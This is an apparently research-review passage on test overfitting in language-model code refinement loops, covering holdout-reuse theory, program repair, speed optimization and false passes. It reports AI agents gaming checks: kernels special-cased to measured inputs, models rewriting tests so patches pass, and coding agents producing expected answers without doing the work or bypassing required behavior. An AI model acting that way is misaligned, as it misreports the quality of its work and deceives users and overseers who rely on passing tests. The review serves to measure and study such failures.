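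The margin protects against a simple attack. A team can submit k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keep those that score at least 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With n test questions, the combined list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although it is built only from random guesses. Under the Ladder, the error of the published best score grows only with the logarithm of k, whatever strategy the team uses.

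### How well the assumptions fit a refinement loop

Both methods assume that the holdout data are a random sample of the cases that matter, but visible tests are often examples that someone wrote to explain the problem. If the only tests are three sorted lists, a program that fails on unsorted lists can still pass, however carefully feedback is controlled.

Having too few tests is another obstacle. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) applies the theory to a loop that ran for ten rounds and measured kernels on three configurations, such as input sizes. Assuming one bit of feedback per round, the bound on the score's error at 95% confidence was 1.33 times the score's entire range, so the guarantee was useless. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real loop returned exact throughput figures for each configuration, which would raise the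 requirement to about 67,000.

Separate results for each test also give much more information than a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the kind of protection the Ladder gives weakens quickly when a benchmark reports several criteria and users can weight them as they like. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria each. When the feedback included scores for the separate criteria, the attacker's system came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. This fell to 49% when the feedback gave only the overall score, and only when it set a new record. The result suggests that detailed feedback can make overfitting easier, but it doesn't predict how often a five-round loop will fail, because the attacks used thousands of submissions and each criterion averaged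 many questions, unlike a single test.

Thresholdout, the Ladder and Gallego's bound also measure success by average scores, but a wrong program that passes the tests can still have an excellent average.

However, these bounds allow for the worst possible strategy, and ordinary developers overfit much less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI agents that developed machine-learning models on eight data sets. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Other agents could often reproduce the results from a 32-token description of the strategy, which leaves little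 room for details specific to the validation data.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. A loop that prints failing tests in the prompt also gives the model the data used to evaluate it, though usually without that instruction. The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 examples, so the good results under limited feedback may not hold when there are only a handful of tests.

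Programs can also overfit by checking which case they are running and branching on it, which is harder for an ordinary classifier to do. Gallego found this in loops where Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for Apple graphics processors, though the prompts did not ask for such shortcuts. One kernel from Opus had a special path for the only polynomial degree that the loop measured. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured cases and 0.90 times as fast on a new one. Of 53 kernels that gained at least 5% on the measured cases, 16 did not keep the gain on the held-out case. Only two of the 16 gave wrong outputs, so most were narrow speedups rather than false passes. The experiment had no independent attempts for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 16 were due to repetition.

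In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate the possible causes of accepting changes that are not real improvements. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, and testing over many rounds creates more chances for a lucky result. Both would happen even with fresh data in every round. Reusing the data adds another problem because later candidates depend on earlier results. Their method returns only the decision to accept or reject, and it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In 200-round searches for better classifiers, all the changes it accepted were real improvements, while under other rules up to 20.7% were not. The final classifiers performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

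The evaluation sets in that experiment had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The method compares two systems by counting the examples on which only one of them succeeds. With three tests, the strongest possible result is that the new program passes all three and the old one fails all three. If two equally good programs had different results on every test, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so three tests cannot meet the usual 5% standard of evidence, even in the first round.

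## Measured overfitting when correctness is the only goal

A loop that only writes or repairs programs usually stops at the first version that passes the visible tests, so a wrong program gains no advantage from being fast. If the loop returns a wrong program that passes those tests, the cause is weak tests, code fitted to the tests, or both.

### Program repair before language models

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured test overfitting in repair tools that used no language model. They collected 998 faulty C programs that students in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis had written for six small exercises, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each exercise had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and the researchers produced the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that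 looks for inputs that reach every branch of a reference solution. A repair tool used one suite, and the other stayed hidden from it.

One tool, GenProg, starts with random patches that delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the program. It favors patches that pass more visible tests, combines and alters them, and repeats until a patch passes every test or time runs out. The other, TrpAutoRepair, tries random single edits, so its patches never build on earlier ones. With the instructor's tests visible, each tool made 62,240 attempts at 778 of the programs and found a passing patch for nearly 60% of those programs.

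For both tools, the median patch that passed the visible tests passed only 75% of the hidden tests, so at least half of these patches failed some hidden tests. Larger visible test suites led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them.

One student's median program failed only when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. When GenProg repaired it using the KLEE tests, one patch returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six visible tests had such an input (2, 0, 1), and its median was the third number. The patch therefore passed all six tests, but it gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, which the student's program had got right. With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that also passed the visible tests and returned the third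 number if no other rule applied. This second patch is right for every input. Smith and colleagues call its checks for equal numbers incorrect, but if two of the three numbers are equal, that value is always the median.

Neither tool could read the tests; each could only find out whether a patch passed them. The students saw only how many tests they passed, and their final programs did not differ significantly from the tools' patches on the hidden tests. So test overfitting does not require knowing what the tests contain. It does not seem to require building on earlier attempts either, because TrpAutoRepair's patches passed 72.1% of the hidden tests on average and GenProg's passed 68.7%. This comparison is rough because the two tools did not repair exactly the same programs.

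### Tests written from a bug report

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* studied language models on 449 real issues (bug reports or feature requests) from Python projects. Issues rarely come with tests, so a system called e-Otter++ wrote a visible test from each issue's description. Another system, Agentless, used the same language model to write a code patch for each issue. The hidden tests were those the project's developers had added with their own fix, along with existing tests that had to keep passing.

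The visible test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. If it didn't, the loop gave the model the results, asked whether the code or the test was at fault, and had the model revise that part. This went on for up to 15 rounds. An unsuccessful revision replaced the previous version only if it had a higher reward,

R = (F + P + C) / 3

where F is 1 if the test fails on the old code, P is 1 if it passes on the new code, and C is the share of changed lines that the test runs.

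The table shows how many patches failed the hidden tests out of those that passed the visible one.

| Model | First patches | Added by refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

In one issue, the web framework Django displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one small dictionary. The first patch failed it. The refined patch, which converted the value to JSON and displayed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed, passed. The developers' test included a value that can't be converted and required Django to display it unchanged, so the refined patch failed.

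Of Claude's 22 newly passing patches, 8 were correct, but one of those had been correct before refinement. Refinement also broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five issues out of the 220 that went into the loop. The original versions of the two broken patches solved their issues but failed the generated tests, so those tests were probably wrong or too narrow.

Some of the false passes may come from changes to the test rather than the code. In 3 of the 22 cases, Claude changed only the test, and in one it changed both. If a wrong patch passes because the model rewrote the test, refinement has created a false pass without making the program worse.

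### Hiding the test from the model

Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by giving the model less information. They first removed the test from the prompt, then also removed the additional hints, such as the suspected faulty line. With both removed, the model received little information beyond the fact that its patch had not yet passed. The table shows false passes among the patches that passed after refinement.

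| In the prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Hints only | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Neither | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

Hiding the test lowered the number of false passes, but also the number of correct patches, from 8 to 5 or 6 for Claude and from 9 to 5 for GPT-4o. The false-pass rate stayed above half in every case. With so few patches, the differences between the rows could easily be chance. Still, the rate should have fallen sharply if copying from the test had been the main cause.

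Better tests had a larger effect. When the loop could use the developers' tests, only 13 of 223 passing patches (5.8%) with Claude and 22 of 194 (11.3%) with GPT-4o turned out to be wrong. However, only the older tests were left to catch errors in this experiment, so an easier final check may explain part of the drop. The developers' tests also did little to help the models solve more issues. Ahmed and colleagues report a gain of only 14 with Claude, about 3% of the benchmark.

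### The same first programs, with and without feedback

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of feedback by having different loops revise the same first programs. Five models wrote short Python programs, such as a web address checker, in which a mistake could create a security hole. The visible and hidden tests covered different kinds of behavior or attack. One address checker passed every visible test but failed hidden tests that used encoded punctuation or several levels of subdomain.

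The models wrote 465 first programs from the task descriptions alone. They could then revise each program up to twice, stopping once it passed all the visible tests. In a separate condition, the models saw the visible tests before writing and made no revisions.

| Method | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| First programs | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Same programs, revised using all error logs | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
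| Same programs, revised using one or two selected failures per round | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |
| New programs, visible tests in the first prompt | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |

The loops did not change the 213 programs that had already passed, so subtracting the first row shows what revision added. After revision, another 147 programs passed the visible tests, but 37 or 38 of them (about 25%) were false passes. That rate is more than four times the rate among programs that passed at the first attempt.

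The loops were still useful. Revision with selected failures fixed 80 programs that had failed the hidden tests and broke none, while revision with full logs fixed 83 and broke 3. But for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on CodeGuard+, three of the four additional passes after revision were false, which raised the false-pass rate from 9.8% (4 of 41 programs) to 15.6% (7 of 45).

The highest false-pass rate came from models that saw the tests in advance and never revised. They produced about as many programs that passed both sets of tests as the loops did (316, compared with 310 or 311), but around 50% more false passes. This suggests that knowing the tests matters at least as much as repetition. But the models were writing new programs, and the study had only 31 tasks, which the models attempted five times each. No difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

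When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the visible tests in advance, it passed all of them in all 55 runs on the CodeGuard+ tasks, so adding a revision loop afterwards changed nothing. Based on the reported percentages, five of those programs failed hidden functional tests and another five failed hidden security tests.

### Correct programs broken without any tests

Revision can also break correct programs when there are no visible tests to fit. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), small models repeatedly looked for bugs to fix in 40 contest submissions for each of 20 problems. The models saw neither tests nor earlier versions, and the researchers checked each version on hidden tests.

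In runs that began with correct code, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit per round. Each round broke 29.3% of the programs that were correct at that point and repaired 6.2% of those that were wrong. If a is the repair rate and b the damage rate, and both stay constant, the share of correct programs eventually settles at

a / (a + b) = 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293) ≈ 17%

whatever it was at the start. The real rates varied with the starting code, so this only illustrates the direction. When the model rewrote the whole file instead, it broke 16.5% of correct programs per round and repaired 4.0% of wrong ones. Repairs outpaced damage only when whole-file rewriting began with wrong code, at 10.1% against 7.3%. Many runs ended in a cycle, with the model making the same change and undoing it indefinitely.

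The same thing happens in Self-Refine, a loop in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and found that it often lowered pass@1. The critic described flaws that did not exist, and the model introduced real errors while trying to fix them. Using a smaller, cheaper model as the critic made this worse and raised the total cost, because the loop ran for more rounds.

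Running the code prevents much of this damage. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared one round of Self-Refine with one round of Self-Debug, which gives the model execution results. Both started from the same programs in 21 model-benchmark combinations. Self-Refine lowered correctness in 16 of them, by up to 8.07 percentage points, and raised it in four. Self-Debug raised correctness in 16, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five.

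Taking the tests out of a loop would avoid overfitting to them, but it could easily cost more correct programs than it saves.

### Revising or starting again

Harder problems could explain much of the gap between 21.8% and 63.6% in the IBM study. Recovery depended heavily on the task in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. When the prompt included no history of earlier attempts, about 38% of the programs that never recovered were the same wrong program all ten times, compared with about 49% when it included the full history.

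*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with fresh attempts on 322 contest problems in which a program must get its input through a limited number of queries to the judging software. The table shows the share of problems solved in five attempts.

| Model | Five independent programs | Five rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 51.3% | 49.1% |
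| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Independent attempts solved more problems than feedback did with every model. Li, Shen and colleagues conclude that feedback mainly repairs technical failures, such as code that does not compile or that breaks the rules for asking questions, while wrong answers remain. But feedback seems to have helped with more than technical failures. For GPT-5.2, the number of wrong answers fell from about 92 after the first round to 65 after the fifth. Their share of unsolved problems stayed about the same, at 60.9% and 62.5%, because the number of unsolved problems also fell, from about 151 to 104.

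These figures can't show which method overfits more, because the benchmark counts a problem as solved if any of the five programs passes its tests, and it has no further tests to reveal false passes. The comparison does weaken the case for revision, since a revision loop that solves no more problems than resampling has little benefit to offset any false passes it adds.

### When hidden tests repeat the visible ones

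Hidden tests can expose overfitting only if they check something the visible tests don't. In *Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis on teaching models to repair code, van der Vleuten (2023) found that in 89 of 1,951 APPS training problems, the hidden tests were identical to the examples in the problem statement, which many repair methods use as visible tests. Many others differed only in formatting, so the real overlap is larger. A program that stored the example answers would pass the hidden tests for these problems, so its measured false-pass rate would be zero.

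The thesis found signs of this in practice. Models with full access to the examples during training wrote programs that overfit them, and van der Vleuten stopped using the examples for training. The APPS evaluation problems have more hidden tests and looked less affected, though only in a quick inspection. Liang and colleagues guarded against overlap by separating the tests by type of attack and searching the prompts for hidden material, so their false-pass rates are more informative than those from a benchmark where the visible and hidden tests may coincide.

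### Repetition as a cause

Both studies that counted false passes before and after feedback found that the rate rose on the same problems, so a visible pass after revision is less trustworthy than one at the first attempt. Revision may not be the cause, because Stroebl and colleagues found a similar rise among independent attempts. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues sampled new programs from scratch for the tasks that had failed, so the effect of revision itself remains unmeasured.

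The share of false passes that arise in later rounds also varies widely. In the IBM study, 50 of Claude's 64 false passes existed before the loop began, and refinement got only a tenth of the failed patches past the visible test. In the security study, 12 of about 50 false passes existed at the start, because revision got more than half of the failed programs past the visible tests. When a loop gets more programs past weak tests, more wrong programs can pass too, even if the model never deliberately fits its code to the tests.

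Revision sometimes turns a correct program into a wrong one, but only two patches in the IBM study and three programs in the security study are confirmed cases. When speed is not a goal, weak tests clearly cause false passes, and repeated attempts produce more of them. It is still unclear whether revising a program produces more false passes than writing a new one.

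## Held-out correctness of code refined for speed

A loop that optimizes code for speed, unlike one that only repairs it, keeps revising a program after it passes the visible tests, and each revision can break the working program. Most of the direct evidence on how often this happens comes from programming-contest problems.

These studies usually report pass@1 on the hidden tests. Let v be the share of final programs that pass the visible tests and f the false-pass rate. If every program that fails a visible test also fails a hidden one, then

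pass@1 = v × (1 − f)

A fall in pass@1 can therefore come from ordinary failures, which lower v, or from false passes, which raise f. If pass@1 drops from 66.6% to 47.8% and there are no false passes, v has dropped by the same amount. But if 70% of the programs pass the visible tests before and after the drop, the false-pass rate has risen from 5% to 32%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing v, or knowing that the loop rejects every revision that fails a visible test.

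### Three kinds of feedback in ECCO

Waghjale and colleagues built the ECCO benchmark from Python submissions to two contest sites. Its test set has 794 pairs of slow and fast programs from 48 problems, with an average of 3.3 visible and 20 hidden tests per problem. In the main task, the model rewrites a slow program to make it faster and then revises its rewrite using one of three kinds of feedback. With self-criticism, the model describes what is wrong or slow without running the code. With execution results, it receives the outcome of each visible test, the time and memory used, and any error messages. The third kind also uses execution results, but the model writes a reflection on them before revising.

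The table shows pass@1 on the hidden tests, followed by the average speedup.

| Model | First rewrite | Self-criticism | Execution results | Reflection on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 49.4%, 1.49 | 26.7%, 1.55 | 39.5%, 1.49 | 26.1%, 2.13 |
| CodeGemma | 42.5%, 1.43 | 15.1%, 2.08 | 33.2%, 1.59 | 29.8%, 1.54 |
| WizardCoder | 34.2%, 1.58 | 8.5%, 2.16 | 20.9%, 1.60 | 18.3%, 2.90 |
| CodeLlama | 57.5%, 1.44 | 15.8%, 2.02 | 54.6%, 1.51 | 16.2%, 1.37 |
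| DeepseekCoder | 29.8%, 2.11 | 13.6%, 2.73 | 27.4%, 2.34 | 19.6%, 3.54 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6%, 1.64 | 47.8%, 2.72 | 60.8%, 2.19 | 58.8%, 2.39 |

The slow programs were correct to begin with, but even GPT-4o broke a third of them in its first rewrite. Refinement then lowered pass@1 for every model, whatever the feedback. Execution results lowered it the least, by 2.4 to 13.3 points, while self-criticism lowered it by 16.2 to 41.7.

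The higher average speedups from self-criticism overstate its benefit. GPT-4o's average rose to 2.72, but only 42.5% of its programs ran faster than the originals, compared with 48.8% when it received execution results. The higher average came from larger gains on fewer programs, and some of those programs were probably wrong. With self-criticism, DeepseekCoder made 26.8% of programs faster, but only 13.6% passed the hidden tests. If both figures are shares of all the pairs, at least about half of the faster programs were incorrect.

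### Mostly ordinary breakage

Waghjale and colleagues don't describe a step that checks the final program on the visible tests and reverts to an earlier version if it fails. The losses in the table therefore mix ordinary failures with false passes, and the published figures don't give v.

Still, test overfitting can't explain the self-criticism results, because the model never sees the visible tests or their results, and the loop doesn't use them to select a program. Yet self-criticism gave the lowest pass@1 for five of the six models. Comparing the other two versions also suggests a cause other than overfitting. Both use the same execution results, but adding a written reflection lowered pass@1 for all six models, and for CodeLlama it fell from 54.6% to 16.2%. Waghjale and colleagues suggest that written feedback conveys high-level optimization strategies well but is poor at conveying what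 the program must do. A model that follows such advice probably makes larger changes and breaks more code.

Other results from ECCO also link high correctness to small speedups. After fine-tuning on sequences of submissions by the same programmer, DeepseekCoder reached a pass@1 of 69.8%, more than twice its score with a plain request, but its average speedup was only 1.01. A model that returned every slow program unchanged would have a pass@1 of 100% and a speedup of 1, so a high pass@1 means little for this task unless the code also gets faster.

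When the models wrote programs from a problem statement instead, refining with execution results did little harm to correctness. GPT-4o solved 25 of the 48 problems at its first attempt and still solved 25 after refining with execution results, but only 18 after self-criticism. DeepseekCoder went from 9 problems to 10 with execution results. These programs did not start from a correct original, so there were fewer correct programs for refinement to break and more incorrect ones to fix.

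### One to four rounds

Waghjale and colleagues ran all three versions with DeepseekCoder for one to four rounds. Pass@1 kept falling in all three, most slowly with execution results. But speedup rose over the rounds with self-criticism and with execution results.

We would expect this from a loop that returns its latest revision, because every round gives the model another chance to break something, as Wang-Lin and colleagues found when small models looked for bugs in correct code without any tests. The size of the effect for DeepseekCoder is also uncertain. Its pass@1 before refinement is 29.8% in the main results and 32.9% in a separate check of three repeated runs. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.4 points it lost with execution results.

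Hajizadeh and Jana also measured pass@1 for their loop with and without a pool of earlier programs. With the pool, pass@1 on EvalPerf stayed level or rose over the rounds for all four models they plotted. Without it, pass@1 sometimes rose and then fell. The loop had the same few visible inputs in both cases, so those falls came at least partly from discarding good programs. A falling curve like ECCO's can be read as a measure of overfitting only if the loop could have kept the earlier program.

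### Programs that already pass the visible tests

ECCO-FIX, a smaller set from the same benchmark, consists of 157 pairs whose input program passes every visible test but fails a few hidden ones. Because every input program is a false pass, Waghjale and colleagues could measure how often another rewrite happens to repair one. The table converts the published percentages into the number of programs, out of 157, that passed all the tests after the rewrite.

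| Model | One plain rewrite | Self-criticism | Execution results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 27 | 12 | 58 |
| DeepseekCoder | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| WizardCoder | 32 | 3 | 23 |
| CodeGemma | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| StarCoder2 | 19 | 15 | 14 |

Waghjale and colleagues conclude that execution results can help a model fix such programs. CodeLlama's results support this, but with execution results DeepseekCoder did only slightly better than with a plain rewrite, CodeGemma did no better, and the other two models did worse. In the best case, 63% of the programs were still wrong.

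Surprisingly, execution results helped, even though a report that every visible test passed gives no information about the hidden fault. CodeLlama may have broken some visible tests in its first rewrite and then used the error messages to write a better program. It may also have replaced the faulty code by chance while trying to make the program faster.

For all five models, self-criticism repaired fewer programs than a plain rewrite did, although a model that reads the whole program could in principle find a missing case that no visible test covers. *RefineRL* trains models to keep looking for defects after the code passes the visible tests. The ECCO-FIX results suggest why such training might be necessary, at least for models of that generation.

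### A loop that rejects failing revisions

Huang and colleagues' loop is better suited to measuring false passes. It starts only from programs that pass the visible tests and rejects any revision that fails one of them, so v can't decrease during refinement. If pass@1 on the hidden tests drops, the false-pass rate must have risen, as long as the tests are sound.

Huang and colleagues report pass@1 on EffiBench before and after optimization for 16 open models. Pass@1 fell by at most 0.5 points for 14 models and stayed the same for the other two. They attribute the losses to edge cases that the visible tests don't cover, and consider the gain in efficiency worth the small loss in correctness.

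But these models solved few of the 1,000 problems, so losing half a percentage point can mean losing a substantial share of their correct programs. The table gives some of the percentages as numbers of programs.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Share of correct programs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 16 | 12 | 25% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 78 | 74 | 5.1% |
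| CodeLlama-34B | 135 | 130 | 3.7% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-33B | 247 | 244 | 1.2% |
| All 16 models | 1,440 | 1,401 | 2.7% |

StarCoder2-15B lost only three correct programs, but these were more than two fifths of its total. Across all 16 models, the net loss was 39 of 1,440 correct programs, or about 2.7%. That is far lower than the losses in ECCO, even though the loop ran for five rounds. Much of the difference probably comes from rejecting revisions that fail a visible test, though the models and problems also differ.

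The 2.7% is a net figure. Refinement could have repaired some false passes while creating others, so the number of programs the loop broke may be higher. But some of the 39 may be correct. Emami and colleagues found that one of the most common defects in EffiBench's tests was requiring outputs in a particular order when the task didn't. A correct rewrite that returned the same items in a different order would fail such a test. Other tests were empty because their generator had produced nothing, so any program would pass them.

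With these reservations, the result meets one criterion for blaming iteration, because the false-pass rate rose on the same problems. But it doesn't show that the later rounds were responsible. Huang and colleagues report time and memory after each of the five rounds but pass@1 only before the first and after the last, so the first rewrite may have caused most of the damage. They also don't report how many of the initial programs passed the visible tests, which is needed to calculate the false-pass rate itself.

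### Results with newer models

Hajizadeh and Jana reran both loops on ECCO's version of the task that starts from a problem statement. Compared with a program the model wrote directly, refinement with execution results raised pass@1 in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. GPT-4o mini fell the most, from 82.2% to 67.8% on EvalPerf, while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash rose from 82.2% to 83.9% on the same benchmark. For DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and GPT-5 mini, no loss was larger than three programs.

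Adding a written reflection lowered pass@1 in all nine combinations. GPT-5 mini's pass@1 fell from 85.6% to 67.8% on EvalPerf, so better models alone have not prevented these drops.

The most informative results for Huang and colleagues' loop are on EvalPerf, where the final evaluation uses many more inputs than the loop. The number of correct programs fell from 105 to 102 for GPT-4o mini and from 104 to 101 for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and rose from 102 to 103 for GPT-5 mini. Both losses are about 3%, close to the average in the original study. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of three programs is weak evidence by itself.

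*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version of this loop on data-science problems from Stack Overflow. A revision had to pass all the visible tests and run faster than the best program so far. The loop ran for three rounds on programs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 that had already passed every test. In a second version, the prompt also included a guide to common inefficiencies, such as loops that a single array operation could replace.

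The table shows the number of tasks for which the loop accepted a faster program, and the number of programs that turned out to be wrong or slower in the final evaluation. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and prompt | Starting programs | Tasks with an accepted revision | Became wrong | Still correct but at least 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 577 | 226 | 4 | 18 |
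| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guide | 577 | 293 | 11 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 402 | 211 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 with guide | 402 | 266 | 9 | 9 |

Gong and colleagues note that refinement rarely breaks correctness, since at least 97% of the starting programs stayed correct. Many of those programs never changed, so the error rate among tasks with an accepted revision is a better estimate of the risk a user takes by accepting a faster version. Between 1.8% and 3.8% of those tasks ended with a wrong program.

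The final evaluation was also easier to pass because the loop had already seen about 27 of its roughly 39 tests per task. The other 12 were stress tests, designed mainly to measure speed on larger inputs. An error that appears only on unusual small inputs could therefore go undetected in both stages. A correct program could also fail if it took more than five seconds on a stress test, so some of the failures may be due to slowness.

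More than half of the regressions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were correct programs that had become slower. The loop compared speeds on the visible tests, while the final score included the larger inputs. A change that speeds up a program on a short list can slow it down on a long one. Timing noise may explain some of these cases, because Gong and colleagues averaged only three timed runs.

The first round produced 69% to 75% of the accepted revisions, and the third produced only 10 to 32 per setting. Later rounds therefore had fewer chances to introduce errors, but the published results don't show which round produced each wrong program. They also can't show whether refinement repaired any false passes, because every program in the experiment started out correct.

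### The fourth-round peak in SBLLM

SBLLM, Gao and colleagues' search system, has a stronger final check than ECCO, with about 96 hidden tests per problem instead of 20. With ChatGPT on Python, its top-ranked program was wrong about 10% of the time, if the reported reduction of 17.18% is in percentage points. The simpler prompts, which did not use the visible tests for ranking, were wrong at least 27% of the time. The 10% is an upper limit on the share of false passes because it also includes problems where no candidate passed the visible tests.

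Gao and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds from one to five. Results peaked at the fourth round on C++ but improved with every round on Python. The researchers attributed the C++ peak to overfitting but did not test that explanation.

SBLLM's way of keeping candidates makes some kind of selection error likely. The best program from the fourth round remains available in the fifth, so a new program can take first place only if it appears faster on the visible tests. If the final score then falls, the new program must be wrong on the hidden tests (a false pass), slower on them (a narrow speedup), or ranked first because of a lucky timing. A lucky timing has nothing to do with fitting the code to the tests.

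False passes may not have been the main cause. The Python problems came from the same collection and had equally few visible tests, yet the Python results continued to improve. A handful of programs could also create or remove a peak in the C++ results, because at the chosen setting of four rounds SBLLM optimized only 5.93% of the C++ test set, which is fewer than 60 programs.

C++ could nevertheless be more vulnerable. Because the compiler already makes many of the easy optimizations, a rewrite that still appears much faster may be more likely to have skipped necessary work. Counting the incorrect programs that passed the visible tests after the fourth and fifth rounds would have shown whether this happened.

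Gao and colleagues chose four rounds as the standard setting because of this result, which apparently came from the same hidden tests as the final scores. If so, they tuned the method on the tests used to score it, and its reported performance may be too high. The effect is probably small, since they made only one choice among five settings.

### The missing false-pass rate

None of these studies reports the false-pass rate after each round. Most give pass@1 and speedup, and some give less. Emami and colleagues list one pass@1 for each model and setting in their rerun with 11 newer models, so their results can't show how many correct programs the five rounds broke. Pass@1 can also fall easily for other reasons. When they halved the maximum output length, GLM-4.7-Flash's pass@1 dropped from 25.0% to 9.3% on the same problems and tests.

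The evaluation can also be too lenient to reveal false passes. *FasterPy* (2025), a system for optimizing Python code, uses only three or four tests per program. Its accuracy score is the average share of output lines that are correct, so a program can earn partial credit for a wrong answer. This score may be useful for comparing models, but a user replacing working code needs every output line to be correct.

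Larger hidden test sets also miss errors. Chambon and colleagues found that, in a sample of 300 contest problems, an average of 8.27% of wrong solutions passed all the original tests. Adding generated tests reduced this to 2.11%, and the number of problems on which more than 5% of wrong solutions passed fell from 81 to 27. ECCO's hidden tests come from the AlphaCode collection, as do those in SBLLM's evaluation, but ECCO has only about a fifth as many per problem. Some programs counted as correct in ECCO's results are therefore probably wrong.

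*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) provides evidence that overfitting can be common in longer searches. It compares four systems that develop programs through repeated mutation and selection. The problems it uses include ALE, a set of contest problems scored by solution quality. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their ALE problems. The paper recommends publishing a score on private tests alongside the public one. A lower private score doesn't necessarily mean a program is incorrect, so this 30% can't be compared with the 2% to 4% of accepted revisions that were wrong in the data-science study.

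Measuring the false-pass rate by round would take little extra work. These loops already run their programs on the visible tests, so researchers would only need to save the selected program after each round and run it on the hidden tests after the search ends, with no further model calls. For each round, they could then report how many programs passed the visible tests and how many of those were wrong, both for all problems and for those where the first program was correct.

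## Coding agents and GPU kernels checked on unseen inputs

By 2026, models were working on much larger jobs than contest programs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives coding agents whole applications and lets them change the code, the compiler options and the runtime settings. Other systems write kernels to replace parts of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. In both cases, the visible check is usually a benchmark script that tests the outputs and times the program. An agent that can read the script can see which inputs it uses and what it measures. Several 2026 studies therefore run the finished code on inputs the agent hasn't seen, or examine what made the code faster.

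### Seven speedups struck out

Cui and colleagues tested seven agents on twelve C programs of 11,000 to 300,000 lines, all correct but deliberately slow. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, such as Codex or Claude Code, that lets the model edit files and run commands. The agents had the benchmark program and a test script, but the scoring also used hidden correctness tests. An automated screen picked out suspicious results, and a performance expert then examined the code, the timing logs and the record of the agent's work.

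The paper lists seven shortcuts among the 84 combinations of agent and task. The speedups recorded for these shortcuts include 108×, 110× and 493×, while the largest speedup Cui and colleagues accepted was 23.5×. They reran six of the seven cases with stricter instructions and discarded the other.

| Reason for striking out the speedup | Cases | Speedup in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the expected answers without doing the work | 4 | 13.1, 11.9, 10.3 and 1.0 |
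| Bypassed behavior the program was supposed to have | 2 | 1.2 and 1.1 |
| Substituted a different build product | 1 | Discarded |

One of the four cases in the first row also altered the program's output. Agents using GPT-5.5 produced six of the seven shortcuts, and an agent using Kimi-K2.6 produced the other. Both models used the same shortcut on a program for solving large systems of equations. In the rerun, the GPT-5.5 agent made that program 13.1 times as fast, while the Kimi-K2.6 agent's version ran at about the program's original speed. An agent may therefore take a shortcut even when it could make a real improvement.

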